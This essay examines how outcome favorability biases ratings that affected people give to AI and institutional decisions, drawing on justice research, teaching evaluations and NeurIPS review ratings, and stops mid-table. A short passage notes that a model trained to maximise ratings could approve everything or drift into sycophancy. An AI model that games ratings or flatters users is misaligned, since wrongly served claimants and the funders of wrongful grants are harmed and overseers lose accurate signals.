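# Using ratings from people subject to AI decisions when favorable outcomes drive their ratings

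## What a rating from an affected person measures

Algorithms already help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a university place. AI systems can also settle whole cases, such as whether a benefit claim succeeds, a shop refunds a purchase or a platform removes a post. An organization that runs such a system will want to know how well it decides. A cheap way to find out is to ask the people whose cases it decided, usually with one short question and a scale from one to five. Here, an *affected person* is someone who receives a decision from such a system and is then asked to rate it.

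The organization may use the ratings to compare two systems, choose which version to keep, or train the system further. Each use assumes that a higher rating means a better decision. But the raters wanted something from the system, and only some of them got it. The difference in ratings between those who did and those who didn't may have little to do with whether their cases were decided correctly.

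### Favorable, fair and correct

*Outcome favorability* is whether the decision gave the affected person what they wanted. For most claims this is a matter of fact, such as whether the money was paid. *Outcome fairness* is whether the person thinks the result was deserved. People can dislike a result they think they deserved, or enjoy one they know they didn't. Psychologists who study justice in workplaces and courts have spent decades separating the two. Colquitt writes in *Organizational Justice* (2012), a review of that research, that people ask "Was that fair?" as well as "Was that good?", and hundreds of studies have found that people answer the two questions differently.

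In the classic 1965 account of outcome fairness, which this literature calls distributive justice, people see an outcome as fair when the ratio of what they got to what they put in matches that of somebody similar. Later theorists added that people also accept equal shares when the aim is group harmony, and shares according to need when the aim is personal welfare. So two people who agree on the facts of a refused housing benefit can still disagree about whether the refusal was fair, because they apply different norms.

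*Correctness* is a property of the decision, not a perception of it. A decision is correct if it was right under the rules and facts that should govern it, whoever benefits. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) uses a simple version of this idea in a model of officials who hand out benefits. Each case has a true state, either "give" or "refuse", and a decision is worth 1 if it matches the true state and 0 if it doesn't. How much the applicant enjoys the benefit is a separate quantity in the model.

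A correct decision can also have an unfair outcome. Suppose a claimant files a day late because of a hospital stay, and the rules allow no exceptions. The refusal is correct, but the claimant will probably think it unfair, perhaps with good reason. A low rating in that case is a complaint about the rule, which may be worth hearing but is not evidence that the system misapplied the rules.

That leaves how the system reached the decision. *Procedural justice* is the perceived fairness of how someone made a decision. Colquitt traces it to two lines of work. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, studying legal disputes, argued in 1975 that people see a procedure as fair when they can voice their concerns in an effort to influence the result. Gerald Leventhal, writing in 1980 about how organizations allocate resources, proposed that a fair procedure treats cases consistently, suppresses bias, uses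 accurate information, allows for correction and meets ethical standards. A claimant can in principle judge some of this, such as whether anyone read the documents or whether there was a way to appeal, without knowing whether the decision was correct.

Survey data don't separate these concepts cleanly. Colquitt reports that meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) put the correlation between people's ratings of distributive and procedural justice at about .50 to .60. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) also argued in *An integrative framework* that how much a fair procedure matters to people depends on how favorable the outcome was. A single score out of five therefore combines reactions to the outcome, its fairness and the fairness of the procedure, in proportions that nobody can determine from the score.

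An experiment can separate the effect of a favorable outcome from the effect of an algorithm's fairness. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, told workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk about an algorithm that would award a valuable qualification. To vary outcome favorability, they showed each worker a "pass" or a "fail" that they had in fact drawn at random. To vary the fairness of the algorithm's outcomes, they described its error rates as either nearly equal or very unequal across demographic groups. Because the pass or fail was random, it contained no information about the algorithm's quality, so any difference it made to the fairness ratings came from passing or failing alone. The researchers found such a difference and warned that anyone who evaluates an algorithm through user feedback must account for an "outcome favorability"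 bias.

The more general name is *outcome-induced bias*: the part of a rating that comes from the outcome the rater received and not from the quality of the thing rated. The term comes from Wang, Stelmakh and colleagues (2020), in *Debiasing Evaluations That are Biased by Evaluations* (a different Wang), who had teaching and scientific peer review in mind. Students rate a course more highly when they get better grades in it. Authors rate the reviews of their papers more highly when the reviews are positive. The statistical model is a short sum:

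rating = true quality + bias from the outcome + noise

Collecting more ratings reduces noise but not the bias from favorable outcomes, so a thousand ratings from students with inflated grades are as biased as fifty.

Whether the effect of outcomes on ratings is a bias depends on what the ratings are used for. If a shop asks "How happy are you with your refund?", a customer who got no refund and answers "not at all" has answered accurately. The shop makes an error if it takes that answer as a measure of whether refusing the refund was right.

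### A confusing neighbor: outcome bias

Psychologists have long used the similar phrase *outcome bias* to mean something different: judging a decision by its later consequences. The standard demonstration is Baron and Hershey (1988), *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*. In one case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that keeps him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated that decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their mean rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across seven such pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70 points.

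The students knew the odds the physician had faced, so the result gave them no information about the quality of the choice, and those who were asked agreed that outcomes should not count. The sample was only twenty students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication with 692 participants, found the same effect.

Baron and Hershey's raters had no stake in the decisions they judged, and the outcomes were a matter of luck that came afterward. For an affected person, the outcome is the decision itself, which is either favorable or unfavorable to them. The effect of a favorable decision and the effect of later events can push ratings in opposite directions. For example, a borrower might be approved for a loan and go bankrupt two years later because of the repayments. The borrower would rate the decision highly on the day of approval because it was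 favorable, but might rate it badly after the bankruptcy because of what followed. Neither rating shows whether the lender was right to approve the loan given what it knew. Some recent work on AI decisions calls both effects "outcome bias", so readers can't tell from the term alone which one is meant.

### Four kinds of decision, and who speaks up about them

A decision on a claim has four possible outcomes. The system can grant a valid claim (a *correct grant*), deny an invalid one (a *correct denial*), grant an invalid one (a *wrongful grant*), or deny a valid one (a *wrongful denial*). The affected person is pleased by either kind of grant and disappointed by either kind of denial. If people rated only what they got, a wrongful grant would score as well as a correct one.

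Wrongful denials are also more likely to come to light than wrongful grants. Someone wrongly denied a benefit has every reason to complain, while someone wrongly granted one would lose money by reporting the mistake. This asymmetry is the basis of Prendergast's 2003 model, in which applicants who get a benefit by mistake do not complain, so investigations that start from complaints miss those mistakes. An official who fears investigation then has a motive to give people what they ask for even when it is wrong. One of Prendergast's examples is a police officer who avoids making an arrest because it might lead to a complaint.

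The modeling assumption that people do not complain about errors in their favor understates their honesty, by an amount that depends on the setting. For *Groceries delivered by mistake*, Tobol, Siniver and Yaniv (2025) added a jar of coffee worth about $10 to delivery crates at a family-run supermarket in Tel Aviv and recorded which customers called to report it. Of 622 customers, 517 did not. Among those who had ordered through the supermarket's app, 9.9% reported the extra jar, compared with 49.0% of those who had picked out their groceries in person and left them with the delivery manager. Customers chose how to order, so the gap may partly reflect differences between people who use the app and people who don't, although it remained after adjusting for how long and how often they had been ordering and how much they spent. Some customers who didn't report the coffee may not have noticed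 it.

Restaurant customers in the Czech city of Brno were much more honest. In *A field experiment on dishonesty* (Procházka, Fedoseeva and Houdek, 2021), waiters gave customers too much change, and 70% of the 219 customers returned the extra money, compared with only about a third in the Israeli experiment that the study repeated. Customers were more likely to return the larger sum than the smaller one (80% against 62%). So people do sometimes report errors that benefit them, but an automated claims system has more in common with the grocery app than with a waiter at the bar.

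Even honest people may not report an error in their favor, because they may not know about it. A customer who receives coffee they didn't order can recognize the mistake, but a claimant whose benefit is approved usually doesn't know that a clerk or a model misread the income threshold. Most people who apply for something believe they qualify, and approval confirms that belief.

### A worked example

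A hypothetical example shows how far ratings can mislead. An office receives 1,000 claims, of which 600 are valid and 400 are not. System A decides 90% of each kind correctly, so it is right in 900 cases. It grants 580 claims, of which 540 are valid and 40 are invalid ones granted by mistake. System B grants every claim, so it is right only in the 600 cases where the claim happened to be valid.

Now suppose everybody answers the survey, and that ratings follow a simple rule:

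mean rating = *a* + *f* × (share of claims granted) + *c* × (share of claims decided correctly)

Here *a* is a starting level, *f* is the weight people put on a favorable outcome, and *c* is the weight they put on correctness. Let *a* = 2, *f* = 2 and *c* = 0.5. These people do care about correctness, just less than they care about winning. Each person's rating then depends only on which of the four kinds of decision they received:

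| Decision | Rating each person gives | People under System A | People under System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct grant | 4.5 | 540 | 600 |
| Wrongful grant | 4.0 | 40 | 400 |
| Correct denial | 2.5 | 360 | 0 |
| Wrongful denial | 2.0 | 60 | 0 |
| **Mean rating** | | **3.61** | **4.30** |

System B scores well above System A, even though it gets 400 cases wrong and System A gets only 100 wrong. Even a flawless system, which granted exactly the 600 valid claims, would score 2 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 3.70, which is lower than the score of System B, which doesn't examine claims at all.

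Changing the decision on an invalid claim from a denial to a grant adds *f* to the total of all ratings because the claimant gets a favorable outcome, and subtracts *c* because the decision is now wrong. The total changes by *f* − *c*. For a valid claim, the same change adds *f* + *c*, since the claimant wins and the decision becomes correct. Granting valid claims therefore always raises the total, and granting invalid ones raises it whenever *f* is larger than *c*. In that case, the policy with the highest total is to grant every claim. If *c* is larger than *f*, it is to decide every claim correctly.

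That condition concerns the best possible policy. When the choice is between two imperfect systems, ratings can favor the less accurate one at an even lower value of *f*. Moving from System A to System B turns 420 denials into grants, which adds 420 × *f* to the total rating, and reduces the number of correct decisions by 300, which subtracts 300 × *c*. System B therefore gets the higher total when *f* exceeds about 0.71 × *c*. People could put more weight on correctness than on winning and still, in total, rate the rubber stamp above the more accurate System A, because System A's 60 wrongful denials lower its rating on both counts.

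The straight-line formula is a convenience. The argument requires only that a person with an invalid claim would rate an undeserved grant higher than a refusal. If so, a system that maximizes ratings will grant the claim. For these people, *c* seems unlikely to be large, because to give credit for a correct refusal they would have to recognize it as correct, usually without seeing the full rules or anyone else's file. Experiments on AI decisions suggest that *f* is substantial. In *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026), for example, students' ratings of how a university allocated course topics followed the favorability of the result.

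The example assumes that the number of grants is unlimited and that only claimants are surveyed. The first assumption fails for a scholarship fund with exactly 100 awards. The fund cannot approve more applicants to raise its mean rating, so the *f* term stays constant and only correctness can change the mean. Benefit claims, refunds and decisions to leave a post up usually have no such hard cap. Surveying only claimants also leaves out the taxpayers who fund a wrongful grant and the users who have to read an abusive post that stayed up.

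Feedback can still be useful. In *Consumers and Agency Problems*, Prendergast (2002) argued that it improves decisions when customers want the same result as the organization. When they want something different, as is common with public benefits, it can leave everyone worse off on balance. A claims office faces both situations at once, because the 600 people with valid claims want the same result as the office, the other 400 do not, and their ratings are combined. A person in charge of System A might notice what the survey was rewarding and resist. A model trained to raise its ratings has no such check built in. One possible result is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

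Organizations can respond to this problem in four main ways. They can make their procedures fair and visible enough that people can judge how a system decided as well as whether they won. They can exclude affected people's ratings when assessing decisions. They can treat low ratings and complaints as reports of possible error and review the cases behind them. Or they can statistically adjust the ratings for the outcome each person received and check them against a *ground-truth audit*, in which qualified reviewers decide a sample of the cases again.

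## The view that fair procedures let people judge more than whether they won

The claimants in the worked example reacted only to whether they won and whether the decision was correct, and most of them could not tell whether it was correct. Procedural justice researchers would object that the example leaves out what claimants see best, such as whether the office asked for their side of the case. If claimants give such things a lot of weight, a rating from someone who lost can still be informative.

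A court program in New Jersey suggests that people care about procedures as well as outcomes. In the 1980s, the state tried to clear a backlog by sending car-accident suits worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, a short informal hearing whose result either side could reject. Officials assumed that litigants cared about money and that quick hearings would replace slow trials, but cases took longer to finish. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005), by one of the program's evaluators, explains that few of these suits had been going to trial. The hearings mostly replaced private settlements, which fell from 92% of cases to 45%. The reason litigants gave most often was that they wanted to tell their side of the story, and both plaintiffs and defendants rated this above winning or saving costs. They may have given interviewers the answer that sounded noble, but they also acted on it by going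 to hearings instead of settling.

### Control, rules and respect

The research began in the early 1970s, when Thibaut and Walker asked students to judge different ways of settling simulated disputes. They distinguished *process control*, the power to present evidence and arguments, from *decision control*, a say in the result. People who bargain with each other have both. In a trial between opposing sides, they keep process control but the judge decides. They have neither when an idealized inquisitor both gathers the evidence and rules on it. Participants thought procedures were fairer when they kept process control, even if somebody else made the decision, according to *Procedural Justice*, a history of the field (Bobocel and Gosse, 2015). Later researchers renamed process control "voice". A claims office gives applicants no decision control, so on this account the fairness of its procedure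 depends largely on how well they can put their case.

People can put their case without speaking in person. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 civil litigants in California, Oregon and Utah. They preferred procedures controlled by a third party, especially if a lawyer spoke for them, and least liked those in which they would talk freely with the other side.

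Leventhal's six rules cover more of what a claims office does. The last column of the table below applies each rule to a single benefit claim.

| Rule | What it requires | What one claimant can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | Very little without other people's files |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions in the decider | Very little, apart from open hostility |
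| Accuracy | Good information and informed opinion | Whether the office has the claimant's own facts right |
| Correctability | A way to change wrong decisions | Whether there was an appeal and whether anyone answered it |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of everyone affected | Whether the office asked for the claimant's side |
| Ethicality | Agreement with the person's own moral standards | Whether the questions or methods offended them |

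Leventhal was mostly speculating, but later studies support his rules as a description of what people care about. For instance, when Jerald Greenberg asked managers about fair and unfair performance reviews, they mentioned consistent standards and the ability to appeal.

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people also use procedures to learn where they stand in a group they belong to, which would explain why a fair procedure matters even to someone who has lost. In this *group-value model*, people look for neutrality, good intentions in the decider and signs of respect. Thibaut and Walker, and Leventhal, had held that people value fair procedures because they tend to produce fair outcomes, but Lind and Tyler argued that this could not account for all the findings. Tyler and Meares (2014) apply the model to the law, saying that people take their treatment by an official as information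 about how that official sees them and people like them. On this view, someone can lose a claim after a respectful hearing without also learning that they don't count.

Under the model, procedure should matter less to people who don't feel they belong to the group in question. MacCoun describes a survey of union members that supports this prediction. Procedural fairness was associated with willingness to accept a supervisor's decision, except among members who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society.

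The instrumental explanation still has some support, however. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) report in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* that having a say makes people think they will get what they want. If so, having a say makes people view a procedure more favorably partly because they expect to win, and that expectation could inflate even ratings they give before they know the result.

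### How procedure and outcome combine

The best field evidence comes from people who had something at stake. Lind and three colleagues studied litigants in US federal courts in nine states who could accept a nonbinding arbitration award or insist on a trial. Their decision to accept depended more on how fair they thought the procedure was than on the size of the award. The standardized coefficients, which put the two influences on a common scale, were .47 and .20. In a California survey by Tyler and Yuen Huo, trust in the authority (.46) and fair treatment (.32) predicted whether people accepted the outcome of an encounter with police or courts far better than the fairness of the outcome did (.09). The three factors differed little in how well they predicted compliance (.12, .06 and .07).

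MacCoun, who reports both studies, is wary of such comparisons between predictors, because which one appears stronger depends partly on how accurately the researchers measured each and how much each happened to vary in the sample. He considers it more important that the two influences interact.

Brockner and Wiesenfeld gathered the evidence for that interaction from 45 independent samples, which included laid-off workers, bank employees, litigants and students. The usual pattern is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose people rate an office from one to five:

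| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure | Gain from fair procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lost** | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| **Won** | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| **Gain from winning** | 2.3 | 0.9 | |

The rows show that a fair procedure matters a lot to people who lost (1.8) and little to people who won (0.4). The columns show that winning matters a lot when the procedure is unfair (2.3) and less when it is fair (0.9). Both comparisons describe the same effect, so the difference is 1.4 either way. It comes from the top left cell, where people who lost through an unfair procedure reacted far worse than anyone else.

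In one reviewed experiment, by Greenberg, students did clerical work and then had a chance to take more money than they were owed. Some got fair pay and some got less. The experimenter also varied how sound the basis for the pay was and how considerately students were told about it. Students stole the most when both the pay and the procedure were unfair. Another study surveyed 106 researchers who had submitted papers to a psychology journal. The quality of the editor's explanation affected their view of the decision's fairness more if the journal had rejected their paper than if it had invited a revision.

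The table also shows that fair procedures reduce the rating advantage of granting every claim but do not remove it. When claimants think the procedure is fair, a favorable outcome still raises a person's rating by 0.9 points. Suppose System A grants 580 of 1,000 claims and System B grants all of them without looking. If claimants think both procedures are fair, A averages 3.82 and B averages 4.20. The two score about the same only if B's claimants notice that nobody read their files and rate B lower for it, which brings B's average down to 3.80.

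Nobody can tell from the 1996 review how large the shrinkage is in real life. Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not pool the results statistically, because the studies had measured too many different reactions, from organizational commitment to theft. Instead, they tabulated studies that found an interaction on at least one major measure. One of these, a survey of 79 employees whose supervisors had disciplined them, found 5 of 18 possible interactions. They also list several studies that found no interaction and a few that found the opposite. The direction still looks solid across many settings. The deciders in these studies were people, so whether the pattern holds for AI deciders is a separate question.

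Trust also changes the pattern. *Trust in Decision-Making Authorities Dictates the Form of the Interactive Relationship* presents five studies of employees. Those who trusted management reacted especially badly when the outcome and the procedure were both poor, which is the usual result, while those who distrusted management reacted especially well when both were good. So when people already distrust an organization, a fair procedure may improve the reactions of those who get a favorable outcome more than the reactions of those who don't.

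### The exception for self-evaluations

When people evaluate themselves, the interaction is reversed, and outcomes matter more under fair procedures. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues (2002), in *High procedural fairness heightens the effect of outcome favorability on self-evaluations*, surveyed 276 police officers in a large city in the northeastern United States. Each officer described a recent encounter on duty with another officer, rated how it had turned out and how fairly the other had behaved, and filled in a standard self-esteem questionnaire. Better outcomes went with higher self-esteem among officers who reported fair treatment, but there was no detectable relationship among those who reported unfair treatment.

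The explanation is that people who lose after an unfair procedure can blame the decider. Blaming the decider is harder when the procedure was fair, so the result seems to reflect on them. The same reasoning covers the usual pattern, because a fair procedure moves responsibility away from the decider, and the outcome then has less effect on what people think of the decider and more on what they think of themselves. The effect among the police officers was small, with outcome, procedure and their interaction together explaining 3% of the variation in self-esteem. The officers were also recalling dealings with colleagues, not decisions on a claim. But several studies of students had already found the same pattern, and in some of them people who lost thought worse of themselves when the procedure was fair.

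Survey wording therefore matters. Asking people "How do you feel after our decision?" rather than "How fairly did we handle your claim?" invites them to answer about themselves instead of the office, and a fair procedure could then widen the gap between winners' and losers' answers.

### Outcomes also color the view of the procedure

Brockner and Wiesenfeld treated outcome favorability and outcome fairness as one variable because the two are closely related and had produced the same interaction. Skitka, Winquist and Hutchinson separated them in a 2003 meta-analysis of 89 independent samples. According to Bobocel and Gosse's summary, procedural fairness had a smaller effect in studies that measured outcome fairness than in studies that measured outcome favorability. Outcome fairness also affected people's attitudes to the organization and its authorities more strongly than favorability did,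 and at least as strongly as procedural fairness. Procedural fairness had therefore seemed important partly because it was compared with favorability, the weaker of the two outcome measures.

This complicates the view that fair procedures let people judge more than whether they won, but doesn't refute it. It means that people respond to whether they deserved the result, which is closer to correctness than whether they won. However, people tend to overestimate their own contributions, as Brockner and Wiesenfeld note, and so tend to believe that a good result is a fair one.

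Another of Skitka's results is stronger evidence against this view. Changing the outcome affected people's views of the procedure more than changing the procedure affected their views of the outcome. Most theorists had expected the reverse. A claimant who loses is likely to think less of a procedure even when it was the same for everyone, so asking about the procedure does not avoid outcome-induced bias.

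How much an outcome affects people's judgment of a procedure depends partly on which they learn about first. Van den Bos and colleagues (1997), in *Procedural and Distributive Justice*, ran two experiments that varied whether a procedure was accurate, whether its outcome was favorable, and whether participants learned about the procedure or the outcome first. Whichever came first had the stronger effect on what participants judged to be fair. The researchers theorize that people use fairness as a shortcut for deciding whether they can rely on an authority. People need the shortcut most when they know little, so early information has more influence. MacCoun suspects that people seldom learn the outcome first in ordinary life, because field studies regularly find effects of procedure. But a letter that opens with a refusal and then explains the process does put the outcome first. An office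 could instead explain how it decides, and collect ratings, before it announces the result.

The weight people give to fair procedures also depends on when they are asked. Ambrose and Cropanzano followed university faculty through promotion and tenure decisions. Perceptions of the procedure affected attitudes more before the decision and soon after it, but the fairness of the outcome affected them more a year later. A survey in the week of the decision would give a different impression of what people cared about than a survey of the same people a year later.

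Some outcomes seem unfair to people even when the procedure is fair. In an experiment by Skitka and Houston, a fair trial made a verdict more acceptable when the defendant's guilt was unclear. But participants who had independent evidence that the defendant was innocent thought a conviction was unfair no matter how well the court had behaved. Claimants who are sure they qualify are in a similar position, and they may well include many of those wrongly denied.

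### Courtesy and powerless voice

Nearly all of this research measures perceived fairness. Brockner and Wiesenfeld state in their first footnote that they study what people think is just, "rather than any objective definition of justice" in a procedure. These perceptions can be wrong, and a decision-maker can influence them with little effort.

A 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, which MacCoun describes at length, found that letting people comment can raise their fairness ratings even when their comments cannot affect the decision. Students worked on a task for which the experimenter set the workload. One group had no chance to comment on it. A second group heard a demanding but tentative workload, gave their opinions and then got one closer to what they wanted. A third group was told that the decision was final and nothing they said would change it, but that the experimenter would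 welcome their comments anyway. After they commented, the experimenter confirmed the decision. Students who gave their opinions before the decision rated the procedure fairest. But those who could comment only afterward still rated it fairer than those who had no say, and felt they had more control.

Critics of the field worry that authorities can offer dignity and a hearing in place of a fair result, and that people may accept them. They call this "false consciousness". MacCoun describes a settlement conference that a colleague attended. The lawyers had agreed on terms, but the plaintiff's lawyer worried that the client wanted her day in court. So the judge put on a robe, led the client into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun how to make meetings with claims adjusters more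 formal, in the hope that fewer customers would contest their claims.

Explanations have a similar effect. *To justify or excuse?*, a meta-analysis of 54 samples, found that explanations strongly affected how fair people thought a decision was, and more so after unfavorable outcomes. Excuses, in which the decider disclaims responsibility, worked better than justifications, in which the decider defends the decision. Claimants may therefore give a better rating when a refusal letter blames the rules than when it shows why the refusal was right. System B could also invite comments from every claimant, thank them and read none of the comments. If claimants believed their comments were read, its average rating would go back up from 3.80 to 4.20.

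Defenders of the research can answer that people do sometimes care whether fairness is genuine. Matta, Sabey and colleagues (2020) argue that employees react to a manager's reasons for treating them fairly as well as to the treatment itself, so staged courtesy could misfire. But that protects only people who see through it, and the woman in the witness chair apparently did not. Real voice also scored higher than empty voice in the 1990 experiment, though some of the difference may be a reaction to the outcome, because the students with real voice had also watched the workload move in their favor.

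A better answer is that people's perceptions matter for their own sake. LaTour, Houlden and colleagues, including Thibaut and Walker, wrote in *Procedure* that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants see them. A benefits office that humiliates people has done something wrong even if every decision is correct, and the people it humiliated are the ones to ask. This is a good reason to collect ratings of treatment, but not to treat them as evidence of accuracy. Tyler has said that the research is neutral on whether people ought to be satisfied with their legal system.

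MacCoun proposes directly comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. The students in the 1990 experiment felt that they had some control, but under the experimenter's script they had none. An organization can make the same comparison using its own records.

### What to ask, and what to do with the answers

The view therefore supports asking affected people how they were treated, not whether the decision was correct. Questions about particular events are safer than questions about fairness in general, because courtesy and disappointment affect the answers less. "Did the letter state your income correctly?" is a good question because the claimant usually knows more about this than the office does, and the office can check the answer. "Could you send in documents?" and "Did anyone reply to your appeal?" are also good. "Did we reach the right decision?" is a poor question,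 and so is "Were you treated the same as other applicants?", because consistency is a fact about many files and the claimant has seen only one.

An office can learn from the answers that its letters are confusing, its appeals desk doesn't reply or its staff are rude. To limit the influence of outcomes, it can compare people who got the same outcome. If people refused by one branch report worse treatment than people refused by another, the difference isn't simply due to one branch refusing more people. The comparison is still imperfect, because the branches may refuse different kinds of people.

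Claimants' answers about how they were treated cannot show which of two systems is more accurate. Suppose two systems use the same form, letters and appeals desk, but one makes twice as many errors because it misapplies an income threshold that claimants never see. Their treatment scores should be about equal. If the less accurate system also grants more claims, it may even score higher, because people who win think better of the procedure.

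## The view that such ratings should not be used to judge decisions

If ratings can't show which of two systems is more accurate, an organization could assess decisions without them. It could still ask people about its letters and appeals desk, but it would not use their ratings of decisions to choose between systems, train a model or promote an official.

The evidence for this view comes mostly from universities, where students rate the professors who grade them, and from scientific conferences, where authors rate the reviews of their own papers. Both settings offer a second measure of quality to compare with the ratings, which a benefits office usually lacks.

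### Students who rate their professors

A professor's students may do well in an exam because the teaching was good, because better students chose that professor, or because the professor marked generously. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, ruled out the last two explanations by studying the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to sections of its compulsory courses. All sections of introductory calculus share a syllabus and an exam. One professor marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on. Students must then take further courses in mathematics, science and engineering that build on calculus.

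Carrell and West used the academy's records on 10,534 students to estimate how much each calculus professor improved students' results in calculus and in later courses. They ranked the professors on both measures and on how effective students had said they were. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The student ratings had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the professors' estimated effects on calculus results and −0.31 with their effects on later results. The professor who ranked last for later results ranked sixth in the student ratings.

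These professors could not win good ratings with easy marks, so the explanation probably lies in how they taught. All of them saw the exam in advance. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may have kept to the material in the exam, while more experienced ones may have taught a broader course that helped less with it. They admit this is speculation and mention a more cynical possibility, that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterward to make up for it. A poor teacher would then get credit for the students' later effort. The negative correlation also applies only to calculus. In an earlier version of the paper, Carrell and West made the weaker claim that ratings were poor predictors of later achievement across all subjects.

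Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which randomly assigned students who entered in 1998 to a new class for each compulsory course. They estimated how much each of 230 classes affected its students' grades in other courses from that term onward, and compared this with the average rating its students gave. An increase of one standard deviation in a teacher's effectiveness lowered the rating of overall teaching quality by about half a standard deviation, enough to move a teacher from the middle of the ranking to the 31st percentile. As at the Air Force Academy, teachers whose students did well in the exam for the course itself got better ratings. To check whether students were making up for bad teaching with later effort, Braga and colleagues allowed for each student's earlier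 grades, and the estimates of effectiveness stayed much the same.

The Bocconi students filled in their questionnaires before the exam, so their ratings were not a response to grades they had already received. Braga and colleagues propose that students rate teachers on the grade they expect minus the burden of the effort it requires. In their model, a teacher can either drill students for the exam, which gives everyone the same grade *x* for no effort, or teach the subject properly, in which case the grade depends on effort. The burden of effort *e* is *e*²/2*η*, where *η* is the student's ability, so the same effort burdens an able student less.

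In the simplest case, proper teaching makes the grade equal to the effort. A student then does best by choosing *e* = *η*, which gives a grade of *η* and a net benefit of *η*/2. Drilling gives a net benefit of *x*, so the student prefers the proper teacher only if *η* is more than 2*x*. Students whose ability is between *x* and 2*x* get a higher grade from the proper teacher but rate that teacher lower, because the grade took so much work.

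The model predicts that ratings will be closer to a teacher's real effectiveness in classes with many able students, and Braga and colleagues found that they were. Students also gave lower ratings on cold and rainy days, which fits the idea that they were reporting how they felt.

### How leniency can reverse a ranking

Most university teachers, unlike the calculus professors at the Air Force Academy, decide their own students' grades. Suppose each extra grade point, such as a B instead of a C, adds 0.6 to a rating out of five. A strict teacher whose true quality is 3.6 gives an average grade of C and gets a rating of 3.6. A lenient teacher whose true quality is 3.2 gives an average of B and gets 3.8. The worse teacher gets the higher rating because lenient grading adds 0.6, which is more than the 0.4 difference in quality.

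Differences in leniency can swap pairs of teachers like these two, but that alone would not turn a whole ranking upside down. If rating = quality + *k* × leniency, then

covariance(rating, quality) = variance(quality) + *k* × covariance(leniency, quality)

The first term on the right is always positive. If lenient teachers are as good as strict ones on average, the second term is zero, and ratings still rise with quality, though less reliably. For ratings to fall as quality rises, lenient teachers must be so much worse than strict ones that the second term outweighs the first.

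Some evidence suggests that lenient instructors teach less well. In *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom*, Insler, McQuoid and colleagues (2021) studied the US Naval Academy, where students cannot choose their first-semester instructors. In some courses, a committee marks the final exam but the instructor decides the course grade, so the researchers could separate students' performance from instructors' generosity. Students of generous graders did much worse in the next course. Insler and colleagues think that easy grades mislead students about how hard the subject is and how much work college requires. If so, leniency would distort a ranking of instructors in two ways, by raising their ratings and by lowering the quality that the ratings are supposed to measure.

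At the Naval Academy, instructors who raised scores on the committee's exam also improved results in the next course, but in calculus at the Air Force Academy, instructors who raised exam scores tended to worsen later results. So it isn't settled that preparing students well for an exam harms them later, though the case against undemanding teachers is stronger.

A grading rule at Wellesley College in Massachusetts allowed a more direct test of whether grades affect ratings. *The Effects of an Anti-grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) examines the rule, which capped the average grade in most courses at B+. Departments that had graded generously, in the humanities and social sciences, had to lower their grades. Ratings of their professors fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, according to *The Wellesley News*. Ju reports in *The Key Reporter* that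 the share of evaluations that did not recommend the professor rose from about 5% to slightly over 7%, and that the number of students majoring in those subjects fell by about 30%.

The 0.11 drop at Wellesley is modest. A book quoted by Wang and colleagues, who coined the term "outcome-induced bias", reports a much larger effect, saying that instructors can often double their odds of a high evaluation by giving As instead of Bs or Cs. The two figures measure different things, and the Wellesley figure also depends on how far the cap lowered grades, but both indicate that higher grades lead to higher ratings.

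### Authors who rate their reviewers

A peer review resembles a decision on a claim more closely than a course does, because the review recommends accepting or rejecting the author's paper. In *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked volunteers at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference, to score the quality of reviews on a seven-point scale. The 7,740 volunteers who took part were the papers' authors, fellow reviewers of the same paper, the senior reviewers who oversee the process, and outside experts who had not handled the paper. They completed 24,638 evaluations after authors had seen their reviews but before the conference announced its decisions, so the outcome here is the review's recommendation, not the conference's final decision.

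Among evaluators who had not written the paper, scores showed no strong trend with how favorable the review was. Authors' scores clearly rose with it. That could still have an innocent explanation if reviews that recommend acceptance are better or longer. Goldberg and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of reviews, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection, that met these conditions:

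- The same author had rated both, and both were about the same paper.
- The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter.
- At least two non-authors had scored each review, and their average scores for the two reviews were within one point of each other.

They found 418 such pairs. With ties counted as half, the probability that the author scored the accepting review higher was 0.82, compared with about 0.5 for an unbiased author.

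| What authors rated | Scale | Probability that the accepting review scored higher | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.82 | 1.41 |
| Understanding of the paper | 5 points | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Coverage of what a review should cover | 5 points | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Support for its claims | 5 points | 0.80 | 1.28 |
| Constructive feedback | 5 points | 0.77 | 1.15 |

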